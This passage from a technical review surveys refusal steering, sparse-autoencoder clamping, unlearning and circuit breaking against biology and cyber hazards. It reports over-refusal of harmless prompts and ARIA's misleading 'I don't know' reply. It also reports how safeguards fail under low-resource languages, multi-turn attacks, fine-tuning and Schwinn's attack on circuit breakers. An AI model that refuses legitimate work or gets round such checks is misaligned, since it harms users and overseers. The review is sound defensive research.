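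Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With AlphaSteer, three of the four models still answered 94% to 96% of harmless neighbours, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 74%. Its wrong refusals were mostly of harmless prompts that shared the structure of the harmful one, and few were caused by alarming words. CAST's errors on Gemma-3-4B came more from alarming words than from structure. An operator who checks only for sensitivity to alarming words could miss the structural errors.

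A general test of knowledge can miss both kinds. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered dropped by 26 points. With AlphaSteer, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B answered about 95% of the harmless neighbours but each lost about 10 points on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the almost unchanged maths scores that Sheng and colleagues reported. CAST lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.4 points in this study. Canesse and colleagues chose every method's settings using prompts that included close harmless neighbours, which may be why their version of CAST avoided the collapse seen in the other studies.

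Canesse and colleagues also tried a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and the pattern reversed. With constant steering, the model answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbours and refused 62.5% of the harmful prompts. With CAST, it answered the same share of harmless neighbours but refused only 44.6% of the harmful prompts, so the gate reduced protection without preserving any more harmless answers. With AlphaSteer, it refused the most harmful prompts, 79.7%, but answered the fewest harmless neighbours, 74.8%. One large model isn't enough to establish how gated steering scales, but this result is a reason to be careful about applying results from small models to deployed ones.

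PatchBench probably understates how hard it is to tell experts' legitimate requests from hazardous ones. Its harmless requests share either structure or vocabulary with a harmful request, and the unsteered models answered nearly all of them. A question from a vaccine laboratory can share both with a harmful request, along with much of the technical content. The scores also combine cyber requests with requests about weapons and crime.

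### Moving the threshold for a new group of users

A gate can fail when a new group of prompts scores systematically lower or higher. Aziz and colleagues studied this across 23 languages in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six less-resourced ones such as Swahili and Burmese. A harmfulness direction computed from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, but the harmful prompts scored lower on it, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

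Aziz and colleagues therefore kept the direction and changed the threshold. Their gate is a classifier that uses ten directions computed from the widely used languages. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each new language. The gate adds the harmfulness direction to prompts it classifies as harmful and removes that direction from the rest.

Selectivity here is a method's refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. On average, the calibrated gate refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5 points. CAST with the same data scored 33.6, about the same as the unsteered models (34.0), and AdaSteer scored 6.8.

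Without examples from the new language, the gate still helped Qwen and Gemma but lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. In Khmer, for instance, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. Any gate that steers in both directions carries this risk, because when it misses a hazardous request, it removes some of the refusal that the model would have produced by itself. CAST leaves the model's behavior unchanged when it misses one.

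A model can answer a harmful prompt because the gate misclassifies it, or because adding the refusal direction doesn't make the model refuse. After calibration, the gate had misclassified 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. For Qwen, the gate had correctly classified 68% of the harmful prompts it still answered, but adding the direction did not make the model refuse. Developers need to measure the two kinds of failure separately, because better calibration would do little for most of Qwen's failures.

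The same approach might work for technical biology and cyber prompts, which Epifantsev and colleagues found align only weakly with a general refusal direction. A few dozen expert-labelled examples from each domain could show whether moving the threshold is enough. If hazardous and legitimate requests overlap, the gate needs different activations or a probe trained on matched pairs.

### Steering fewer numbers

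CAST steers only when its gate opens, but then it adds the whole vector. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also selects which individual numbers in an activation to change, using two checks on each number. The first, made in advance, tests whether the number reliably differs between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. With 700 examples of each, a number passes only if it is higher in a random unwanted example than in a random wanted one more than about 61% or less than about 39% of the time.

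The second check happens at every step of the answer. For each number, the method fits one bell curve to its values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text, then compares the two curves at the current value. Suppose a number averages 2 in unwanted text and 0 in wanted text, with the same spread in both. The software steers it if its current value is 1.7, because that value more probably comes from unwanted text, and leaves it alone if the value is 0.3.

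Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on reducing toxic language and on keeping a model away from particular subjects. Without steering, 6.5% of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. A method that scales steering by a probe's score lowered this to 3.5%, and adding the two checks to that method lowered it to 0.5% with a similar loss of general ability. Adding the checks to CAST lowered the toxic share from 3.7% to 2.1%.

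The experiments did not test refusals, but the method should also work for them if complying with a hazardous request is treated as the unwanted behaviour. It would probably damage the text less at a given steering strength. The checks on individual numbers wouldn't distinguish a vaccine question from a weapons question unless those numbers differed between the two.

### Refusing and offering an alternative

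A bare refusal gives no help to a scientist whom the gate wrongly stops. ALTSTEER instead makes the model refuse and then offer a safe alternative. Its gate averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and the refusal vector over all layers, and triggers steering only if the average is above zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate caught 77% of harmful prompts, and 96% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It also left maths scores almost unchanged. Because the gate depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse, it may miss hazardous technical requests that only weakly trigger that tendency.

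Kwon and colleagues computed a second vector by contrasting refusals that explain themselves and suggest an alternative with refusals that do neither. They removed the part of it that overlaps with the refusal vector. As the answer proceeds, the software weakens the refusal vector and strengthens the alternative one. At token $i$ of a maximum of $T$, the strengths are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

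For Llama, the starting strengths were 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative, and $T$ was 512. By token 128, the refusal strength had fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength had risen to 1.5.

On four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that contained an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among those answers, the share with unsafe content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so answers with both an alternative and unsafe content went from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives about 90% of the time, and steering changed little apart from a small rise in unsafe content. For most everyday harms, an operator might accept some unsafe content to get more helpful refusals. For hazardous biology, a brief refusal followed by a prepared alternative would be safer.

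## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A difference-in-means vector for refusal may also encode harmfulness, topic or prompt length. Finer control is possible with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. If one feature corresponds to refusing and another to virology, a defender can in principle change either one alone.

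Some defenders amplify a feature linked to refusal, so that the model declines. Others suppress features linked to hazardous biology or hacking, so that the model answers badly.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation $h$ into a list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, a vector $v_i$ of the same length as $h$, and adds up the results:

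$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder's weights and constants, $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. During training, the SAE processes activations from ordinary, unlabeled text and learns to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ with only a few active features.

The reconstruction $\hat h$ always misses something. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that adds the missing part, $h - \hat h$, back at the end. Otherwise the model would lose whatever the SAE failed to capture, and a tester could mistake that damage for an effect of the edit. If the defender clamps feature $j$, meaning that they set it to a fixed value $c$, everything else cancels and the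 new activation is

$$h' = h + (c - f_j)\,v_j$$

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and an SAE has three features, for virology, refusal and malware, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and adds −1, −1 and −6 respectively, and $b$ is zero. A request has the activation (5, 1).

1. Encode: virology scores 5 − 1 = 4, refusal scores 1 − 1 = 0, and malware scores 3.8 − 6 = −2.2, which becomes 0.
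2. Edit: the defender clamps refusal to 3.
3. Decode: 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). The unedited reconstruction was (4, 0), which missed (1, 1), so the final activation is (5, 4).

Another request has the activation (5, 3), so its refusal feature is already at 2. The clamp adds only 1, and this request also ends up at (5, 4). Like affine concept editing, clamping erases whatever the feature encoded about the individual request. It also adds the most when the refusal feature was inactive, which will mostly be on harmless requests.

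The same formula also works for suppression. Setting the virology feature to 0 turns (5, 1) into (1, 1). Setting it to −3 turns (5, 1) into (−2, 1). The encoder never produces a negative value, so this goes beyond removing the feature.

### Choosing a refusal feature

An SAE's features are numbered directions without names, so researchers often have a language model label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that a label can correctly describe when a feature is active but fail to predict the effect of steering with it. They therefore chose a feature by testing how steering with it changed the model's behavior.

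They used Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model that had already undergone extensive safety training. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after its sixth layer, with 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at each token. They then had the model refuse one typical request for weapon instructions and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidate features to an activation of 12 on 250 varied prompts and kept the one that raised refusals of harmful prompts most consistently.

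This approach needs very little data but depends heavily on a single refusal. In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, Bhargav and Zhu (2025) criticise existing approaches for lacking a systematic way to select features, and look for features by contrasting prompts.

### What amplification gains and costs

O'Brien and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 or 12 on every request. They tested the model on WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some of them adversarial, and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. For comparison, they used the system prompt to tell the unsteered model to consider safety before answering.

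| | Unsteered | Safety instruction | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
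| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature made the model refuse many more harmful WildGuard prompts, even though the feature was found in a single refusal about one kind of harm. But the side effects were severe. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 stopped another 5% of harmful prompts but also another 28% of harmless ones. Against the multi-turn attacks, the plain instruction did slightly better than the stronger clamp and left the model's abilities intact. The success rate of attacks asking for malware, the only cyber topic among the five, fell from 80% to about 40% with either clamp and to 8% with the instruction.

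The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are more surprising, because these tests contain nothing to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model didn't refuse any of the questions but got more of them wrong. Its accuracy fell in every subject area of MMLU, where it chose option C far more often than any other.

To find out whether refusal itself was the problem, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with a feature for Western philosophy. Amplifying it made the model discuss philosophy in answer to unrelated questions, and it could lower accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. So the damage seems to come from this way of steering, not from a conflict between safety and ability. They don't claim to know the mechanism, but one contributing cause may be that clamping adds a large amount of an irrelevant direction. On a maths problem the refusal feature would normally be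 near zero, so clamping it to 12 adds nearly 12 units of that direction at every token.

A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Steering raised the refusal rate from 60% to 80% on harmful WildGuard prompts and from 3% to 12% on harmless ones, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 9 points. The reported losses on GSM8K and XSTest were larger, but the steered score is listed as 60.65% on both, so one of the two may be a misprint.

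O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags the prompt or is uncertain about it. They also note that their SAE was fairly small and that a larger one might contain a more precise refusal feature.

### WMDP as a test of hazardous knowledge

Nearly all studies that suppress knowledge in language models measure their success on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the multiple-choice test that Epifantsev and colleagues used to study refusals. It has 3,668 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover bioweapons and bioterrorism, genetics, viral vectors, dual-use virology and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The test also comes with collections of biology and cybersecurity text, some for a model to forget and some for it to retain.

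A model that guesses scores about 25%. If it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of 58.6% thus corresponds to knowing roughly 45% of the answers, and a score of 29.9% to knowing about 6.5%.

The score may drop because the model confidently picks a wrong option, chooses the same letter most of the time, or produces meaningless text, so a drop does not show that the model has started refusing. When a tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters, the model can't refuse. A wrong answer also affects the user differently from a refusal, because a legitimate researcher won't know that a safeguard caused the error.

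### Early attempts to suppress biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, show how a model's score can drop without the model refusing. They took a feature from layer 9 of 18 in Gemma-2B-it that was active on text about mutation, adaptation and selective pressure. One WMDP question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The model gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 99%.

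When Farrell and colleagues set the feature to zero, almost nothing changed. Clamping it to between −10 and −15 began to shift probability from answer A to answer C, and at about −20 the model gave C, a wrong answer, a probability above 99%. It did not refuse to answer, and its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. The feature's highest natural value on WMDP text was about 11, so the effective clamp was negative and roughly twice as large.

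The clamp's effect also depended on the order of the four answer options. It made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders. Farrell and colleagues counted only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in every order. Gemma-2B-it did so on only 172 of the 1,273 biology questions, although it answered 44% correctly in the standard order.

To cover more topics, they suppressed 10 to 50 features at once at layer 3 of a newer model, Gemma-2-2B-it. They chose features that were often active on bioweapons-related text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and clamped each one at every token where it was active. This lowered biology scores about as much as RMU, a method that updates the weights, but did more damage to answers in unrelated subjects.

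To check what the features contribute, they also kept the chosen features as triggers but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much worse in Gemma-2-2B-it, so the directions themselves mattered in that model. It worked about equally well in Gemma-2B-it, which suggests that the features there served mainly to detect biology and that almost any large push would then spoil the answer.

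### Clamping only when a condition is met

Two studies from 2025 improved these results by changing when the clamp applies. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, worked at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, a base model without chat training. They noticed that features are seldom exactly zero, so a rule that clamps any feature above zero applies far too often. One of their methods raises that threshold slightly and clamps five biology features to −300. Another instead clamps a single different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500 whenever any of ten biology features exceeds 0.05.

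Setting the refusal feature to a large negative value lowered the biology score to 27.2%, close to chance. But if the feature is labeled correctly, a negative value should make refusal less likely, and the base model had never learned to refuse in chat. When Khoriaty and colleagues used adversarial text to try to elicit correct answers from the steered model, it produced gibberish. The low score therefore probably reflects disrupted text more than refusal.

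Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, judge the whole prompt before changing anything. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first picks features whose average squared activation is much higher on bioweapons-related papers than on Wikipedia text. It then computes the share of the prompt's tokens on which at least one of these features is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active hazard feature}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

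If eight tokens of a twenty-token request activate such a feature, $\rho$ is 0.4. The gate opens when $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of the Wikipedia passages would exceed it. When the gate opens, the software clamps every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. If the gate stays closed, the model runs unchanged.

The unmodified Gemma-2-2B-it answered 522 biology questions correctly in every order of the answer choices. With the guardrails applied at layer 3, it got 29.6% of these right, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. With the guardrails, the model kept 99.3% of its correct answers on other subjects. The unmodified model answered only 275 of the 1,987 cyber questions correctly in every order, and on these the guardrails again gave a better tradeoff than the four strongest alternatives.

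Those other subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing. For the cyber test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology. Each test therefore left out the legitimate field most likely to suffer, so neither measures the effect on an ordinary virologist or programmer. One variant of the method selects features by searching their labels for "biology" or "cybersecurity", without using any hazardous text, and it still lowered WMDP scores more effectively than RMU did. A gate that works this way may detect the subject rather than the hazard, like Anthropic's original block on biology.

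Another of their experiments had more encouraging results with closely related material. They fine-tuned the model on BBC news articles, then tried to suppress its knowledge of some articles while keeping its knowledge of others. The measure of knowledge fell by 98.5% for the unwanted articles and by only 4.2% for the rest. This requires more than recognising a broad subject, although separating news articles is a different task from separating vaccine work from weapons work.

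The guardrails hold up fairly well when someone fine-tunes the model through a provider's service and the provider controls the surrounding software. A model protected only by RMU quickly recovered its score after fine-tuning on the biology questions themselves. The guardrails slowed the recovery, and a model with both protections stayed near 25% throughout. Like other steering, the clamp offers no protection once the weights are public, so *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains the weights to suppress the selected features.

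### Returning a fixed reply

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features only to decide when to intervene. Its method, ARIA, monitors the features over the prompt and the answer as the model writes it, recording how often each has been active, its highest value so far, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these numbers into a score, and if the score reaches a threshold, the software replaces the model's response with "I don't know."

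This method leaves the activations unchanged, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. It is closer to the probes of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with SAE features as the input and a prepared reply as the output. The table lists it beside the conditional clamps.

| Method | Model and location | Hazard score, before and after | Score elsewhere, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional clamp on biology features | Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | Biology: 58.6%, 29.9% | 57.1%, 55.2% |
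| Conditional clamp on refusal feature | Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | Biology: 58.6%, 27.2% | 57.1%, 53.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 3 | Biology: 100%, 29.6% | 100%, 99.3% |
| ARIA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, selected layers | Cyber: 32.8%, 0.0% | 36.0%, 35.5% |
| ARIA | Gemma-3-1B-it, selected layers | Cyber: 32.2%, 0.0% | 35.9%, 34.5% |

Muhamed and colleagues count only questions that the unmodified model reliably answers correctly, so its score before the guardrails are applied is 100%. Their 29.6% with the guardrails therefore can't be compared directly with the scores of Khoriaty and colleagues, who count every question.

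A model that had only lost its knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, so ARIA's score of zero means that the classifier flagged nearly every cyber question and the software replaced the answer. To the user, this looks like a refusal, although "I don't know" is misleading when the model does know. The scores stayed at or below 0.25% when Li and colleagues reworded the questions, sampled up to 64 answers to each, or fine-tuned the model further.

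The two models had little cyber knowledge to protect, since a score of 32% or 33% corresponds to knowing about a tenth of the answers and guessing the rest. Farrell and colleagues had similarly chosen biology because their models did worse on the other two subjects. ARIA's result is therefore good evidence that the classifier recognises this kind of question in small models, but weak evidence about protecting a model that can help an attacker.

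Because the classifier is linear, Li and colleagues could trace its false alarms to individual features. One feature responded to confident answer openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cyber training examples but unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifier had partly learned the style of the test, much as the prompt-injection probes had learned the type of conversation. Matched harmless examples might help here too.

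### Separating the features from the controller

A gated SAE method may do well because of its features, the rule for selecting them, or the gate. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against crediting the features when studies differ in all three. They call the gate and the rule for intervening the "controller", which largely determines how much protection a method gives for a given loss of ability.

Muhamed and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they tested their features with and without the gate. At clamps stronger than 100, both versions suppressed the biology answers, but the version without the gate lowered accuracy in other subjects, while the gated version kept it above 99%. Better feature selection also lowered the biology score by about 8% on average at equal clamp strength.

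It is less clear whether SAE features are better than plain vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares activations on the same harmful request with and without adversarial wording, selects the features that differ reliably, and shifts them by an average amount instead of clamping them. Across four chat models and thirteen kinds of attack, this method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that change activations directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues report the opposite for another task, controlling which language a model answers in. A difference-in-means vector scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart 42.3, but the two steered at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

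Lamsiyah and colleagues propose settling the question by testing each set of features with each selection rule and each controller, on the same data and with equal tuning effort. For refusals, a study could test an SAE refusal feature and a difference-in-means vector, each with constant steering and with the same gate, then count refusals of hazardous requests and of similar harmless ones. None of the experiments described above tests all four combinations.

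Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe and a direct steering vector when the target is known, since neither requires training an SAE. Training an SAE then needs another justification, such as helping an auditor see which features lie behind a refusal. ARIA's answer-style feature is a good example, because an ordinary probe could have learned the same shortcut, but the shortcut would have been harder to find.

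## Training a model's representations against hazardous content

Steering works only while the operator's software applies it. A developer can instead train a similar change into the weights, as circuit breaking, some kinds of unlearning and activation consistency training do. These methods differ from ordinary fine-tuning in that they set a target for the model's activations instead of the words of its answer.

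### The circuit-breaking loss

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to open its answer with a refusal. If adversarial wording gets the model past that opening, it can still compute the activations that lead to a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model until its activations on harmful text no longer resemble those of the original model.

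The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains another copy on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, such as ordinary conversations and the harmless questions in XSTest. Write $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ for the frozen copy's activation on text $x$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the trained copy's. With harmful text $x_s$ and retained text $x_r$, the loss is

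$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\rVert$$

The first term is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations on harmful text. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so training stops pushing once the two are at right angles. Suppose the old activation is (3, 4):

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | First term |
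|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Training starts with the activation in the top row and moves it towards one like that in the third. The activation (8, −6) would work equally well, because the cosine does not depend on length.

The second term measures how far the activation on retained text has drifted. If the activation was (1, −1) and is now (1.3, −0.6), the difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5.

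The two coefficients change during training to disrupt the harmful activations first and give more weight to protecting the harmless ones later. At step $t$ of $T$, they are $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, so $c_s$ fell from 10 to 5 while $c_r$ rose from 0 to 5. Halfway through, with a new activation of (5, 0) on harmful text and a drift of 0.5, the loss would be 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75.

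Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. They trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, without changing the original weights. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre processor.

When a model already refuses well, a harmful request produces the activations of a refusal, and training would disrupt those activations. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that prompted them, and added ordinary refusals to Llama's retain set. Leaving the refusals out made the model more robust but less capable.

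### Results, and the little that concerns biology and cyber

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a general collection of harmful requests, both in plain wording and under nine kinds of attack not used in training.

| | Mistral 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 57.8%, 4.9% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
| Average success, plain wording and nine attacks | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |
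| Ordinary WildChat requests refused | 2.0%, 3.4% | 2.2%, 6.2% |
| Average on six general tests | 65.4%, 65.4% | 68.8%, 68.3% |

A Mistral model trained on examples of one attack did much worse, with an average attack success rate of 31.7%. It also refused 10.6% of the WildChat requests. Circuit breaking increased Llama's false refusals from 11 to 31 in a sample of 500 requests.

These averages pool every kind of harm, so they don't show how well the method works on chemical or biological requests. The evidence on cyber requests is more direct but limited. Zou and colleagues divided the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model was strongly protected against the category it was trained on. Training on cybercrime alone protected less well against other harms than training on a broad category such as illegal activities.

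Poor transfer between categories is an advantage for an operator who wants extra protection only in biology and cyber. Refusal vectors computed from different categories all seem to make a model refuse nearly everything, so steering needs a gate to limit the protection to those two areas. With circuit breaking, the choice of training data may partly set that limit.

In a test with images, a model under attack answered every malware request, with or without an instruction to be safe. After circuit breaking, it answered none, but the percentages for the other categories imply that there were only five malware requests. In another test, Llama received 100 requests to take harmful actions with software tools, including some cybercrimes. Circuit breaking reduced the share it carried out from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% in an adversarial setting.

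Probes achieve much of the protection of circuit breaking. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data and replaced the answer with a refusal message whenever a token scored too high. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit-broken model. Across five of the test conditions, the average attack success rate against Llama was 32.6% without protection, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with circuit breaking. The attackers did not know about the probes, so these results probably overstate how well probes protect the model.

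Some of the claims for circuit breaking may also have been too optimistic. Zou and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 16% in a setting that gives attackers unusually deep access to the model. Schwinn (2024) reached 100% in the same setting in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

Zou and colleagues designed the method for content that a model should never produce. Detailed help with a biological weapon fits that description, but exploit code doesn't, because security professionals write it with permission. A provider that keeps the adapters separate from the original weights could in principle leave them out for verified users.

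### Pushing hazardous text towards a random point

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the baseline in several of the SAE studies, comes from the paper that introduced the WMDP questions, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Circuit breaking specifies only where an activation must no longer point, whereas RMU gives it a destination. With hazardous text $x_f$ and retained text $x_r$, its loss is

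$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction of length 1 and $c$ is a large number. If $u$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $c$ is 20, the destination is (16, 12). A hazardous passage's activation of (3, 4) differs from the destination by (13, 8), so the first term is 169 + 64 = 233. A passage about a different hazard, with an activation of (4, 1), has the same destination. If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same input for both passages, several times longer than either original activation. Those layers can't retrieve facts about a particular hazard if their input doesn't distinguish it from the other.

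When Zou and colleagues tried this kind of loss in place of their own, training failed to converge. They also found that $c$ needs a lot of tuning.

An earlier form of the method, called CUT, shifted the model's activations in a meaningful direction, from expert toward novice. Li and colleagues had the model read that it was an expert at a subject such as bioterrorism or penetration testing, and then that it was a novice. They subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation and trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text by a multiple of the difference. The hazardous text came from biology papers and from cybersecurity material on GitHub, and the text used to preserve the model's general abilities came from Wikipedia. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two below it.

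The table shows the results for CUT. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, and the other rows give the share of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5%, 29.3% | 76.3%, 30.9% |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9%, 24.9% | 45.8%, 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5%, 57.0% | 72.9%, 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33, 7.20 | 7.65, 7.11 |

Both hazard scores fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. Three other unlearning methods tried on Zephyr left the biology score at 45% or higher and removed more general knowledge. Li and colleagues report the same overall pattern for RMU.

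Scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, by much more than the MMLU average, although scores on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and cyber text for the model to retain, but they found that unlearning worked better with Wikipedia text, because retaining text so similar to the hazardous text made the model relearn the hazardous material. Training therefore separated hazardous biology only from encyclopedia articles, and it removed basic virology knowledge along with the hazardous material. Gates calibrated only on everyday instructions similarly misclassified maths problems.

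To limit the harm to defenders, Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original one to approved virologists and security professionals.

RMU probably does not remove the knowledge, although linear probes trained on the altered model's activations identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that more than the output had changed. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Muhamed and colleagues' experiments support this, since fine-tuning quickly restored an RMU model's biology score.

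Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gave Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B lower biology and cyber scores than RMU did, and slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Garbled text and the refusal rate

The circuit-breaking and RMU losses both move activations to values that the later layers never encountered in the original training, but neither teaches those layers to refuse in response. The layers may instead produce repetitive or meaningless text, as they do when a steering vector is too strong. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the altered Yi-34B answered adversarial versions of two hazard questions with gibberish.

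A circuit-broken model can still refuse politely if it could before the training, especially when the retain set includes refusals. It then produces garbled text mainly when the refusal fails and it starts on a harmful answer. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama the opening of such an answer, its activations changed direction sharply from layer 10 onward before it had generated any text, and their norms often grew much larger.

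This makes a refusal rate hard to interpret. Suppose a circuit-broken model receives 100 hazardous requests, refuses 40 politely, garbles 55 and answers 5.

| How the tester scores the responses | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 40% refused |
| Search for refusal phrases or garbled text | 95% refused |
| Classify which answers are harmful | 5% attack success |

All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only the first would think the model is far less safe than a reader who sees only the third would. On harmless requests, searching for refusal phrases overstates how helpful the model is, because it counts garbled answers as help.

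To measure false refusals, Zou and colleagues searched the outputs of ordinary models for refusal phrases. For circuit-broken models, they also used perplexity to catch garbled answers. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it tends to be high for gibberish. Llama's 6.2% false-refusal rate therefore includes garbled answers as well as refusals. This method could still miss some failures, since a phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict and has low perplexity.

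A vaccine researcher who gets a garbled answer sees what looks like a malfunction and doesn't learn that verified access might exist. Zou and colleagues propose using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker has been triggered, so that the software can stop the answer and display a message. They also mention training the harmful activations towards a refusal direction or the token that ends an answer, but leave both ideas for future work.

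### Matching the activations of a plainly worded request

Activation consistency training avoids the problem by aiming at activations that already lead to a refusal. It relies on the fact that a model often refuses a harmful request in plain wording but answers an adversarial version. Training makes the model's activations on the adversarial version match the original model's activations on the plain one. In Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, the loss is

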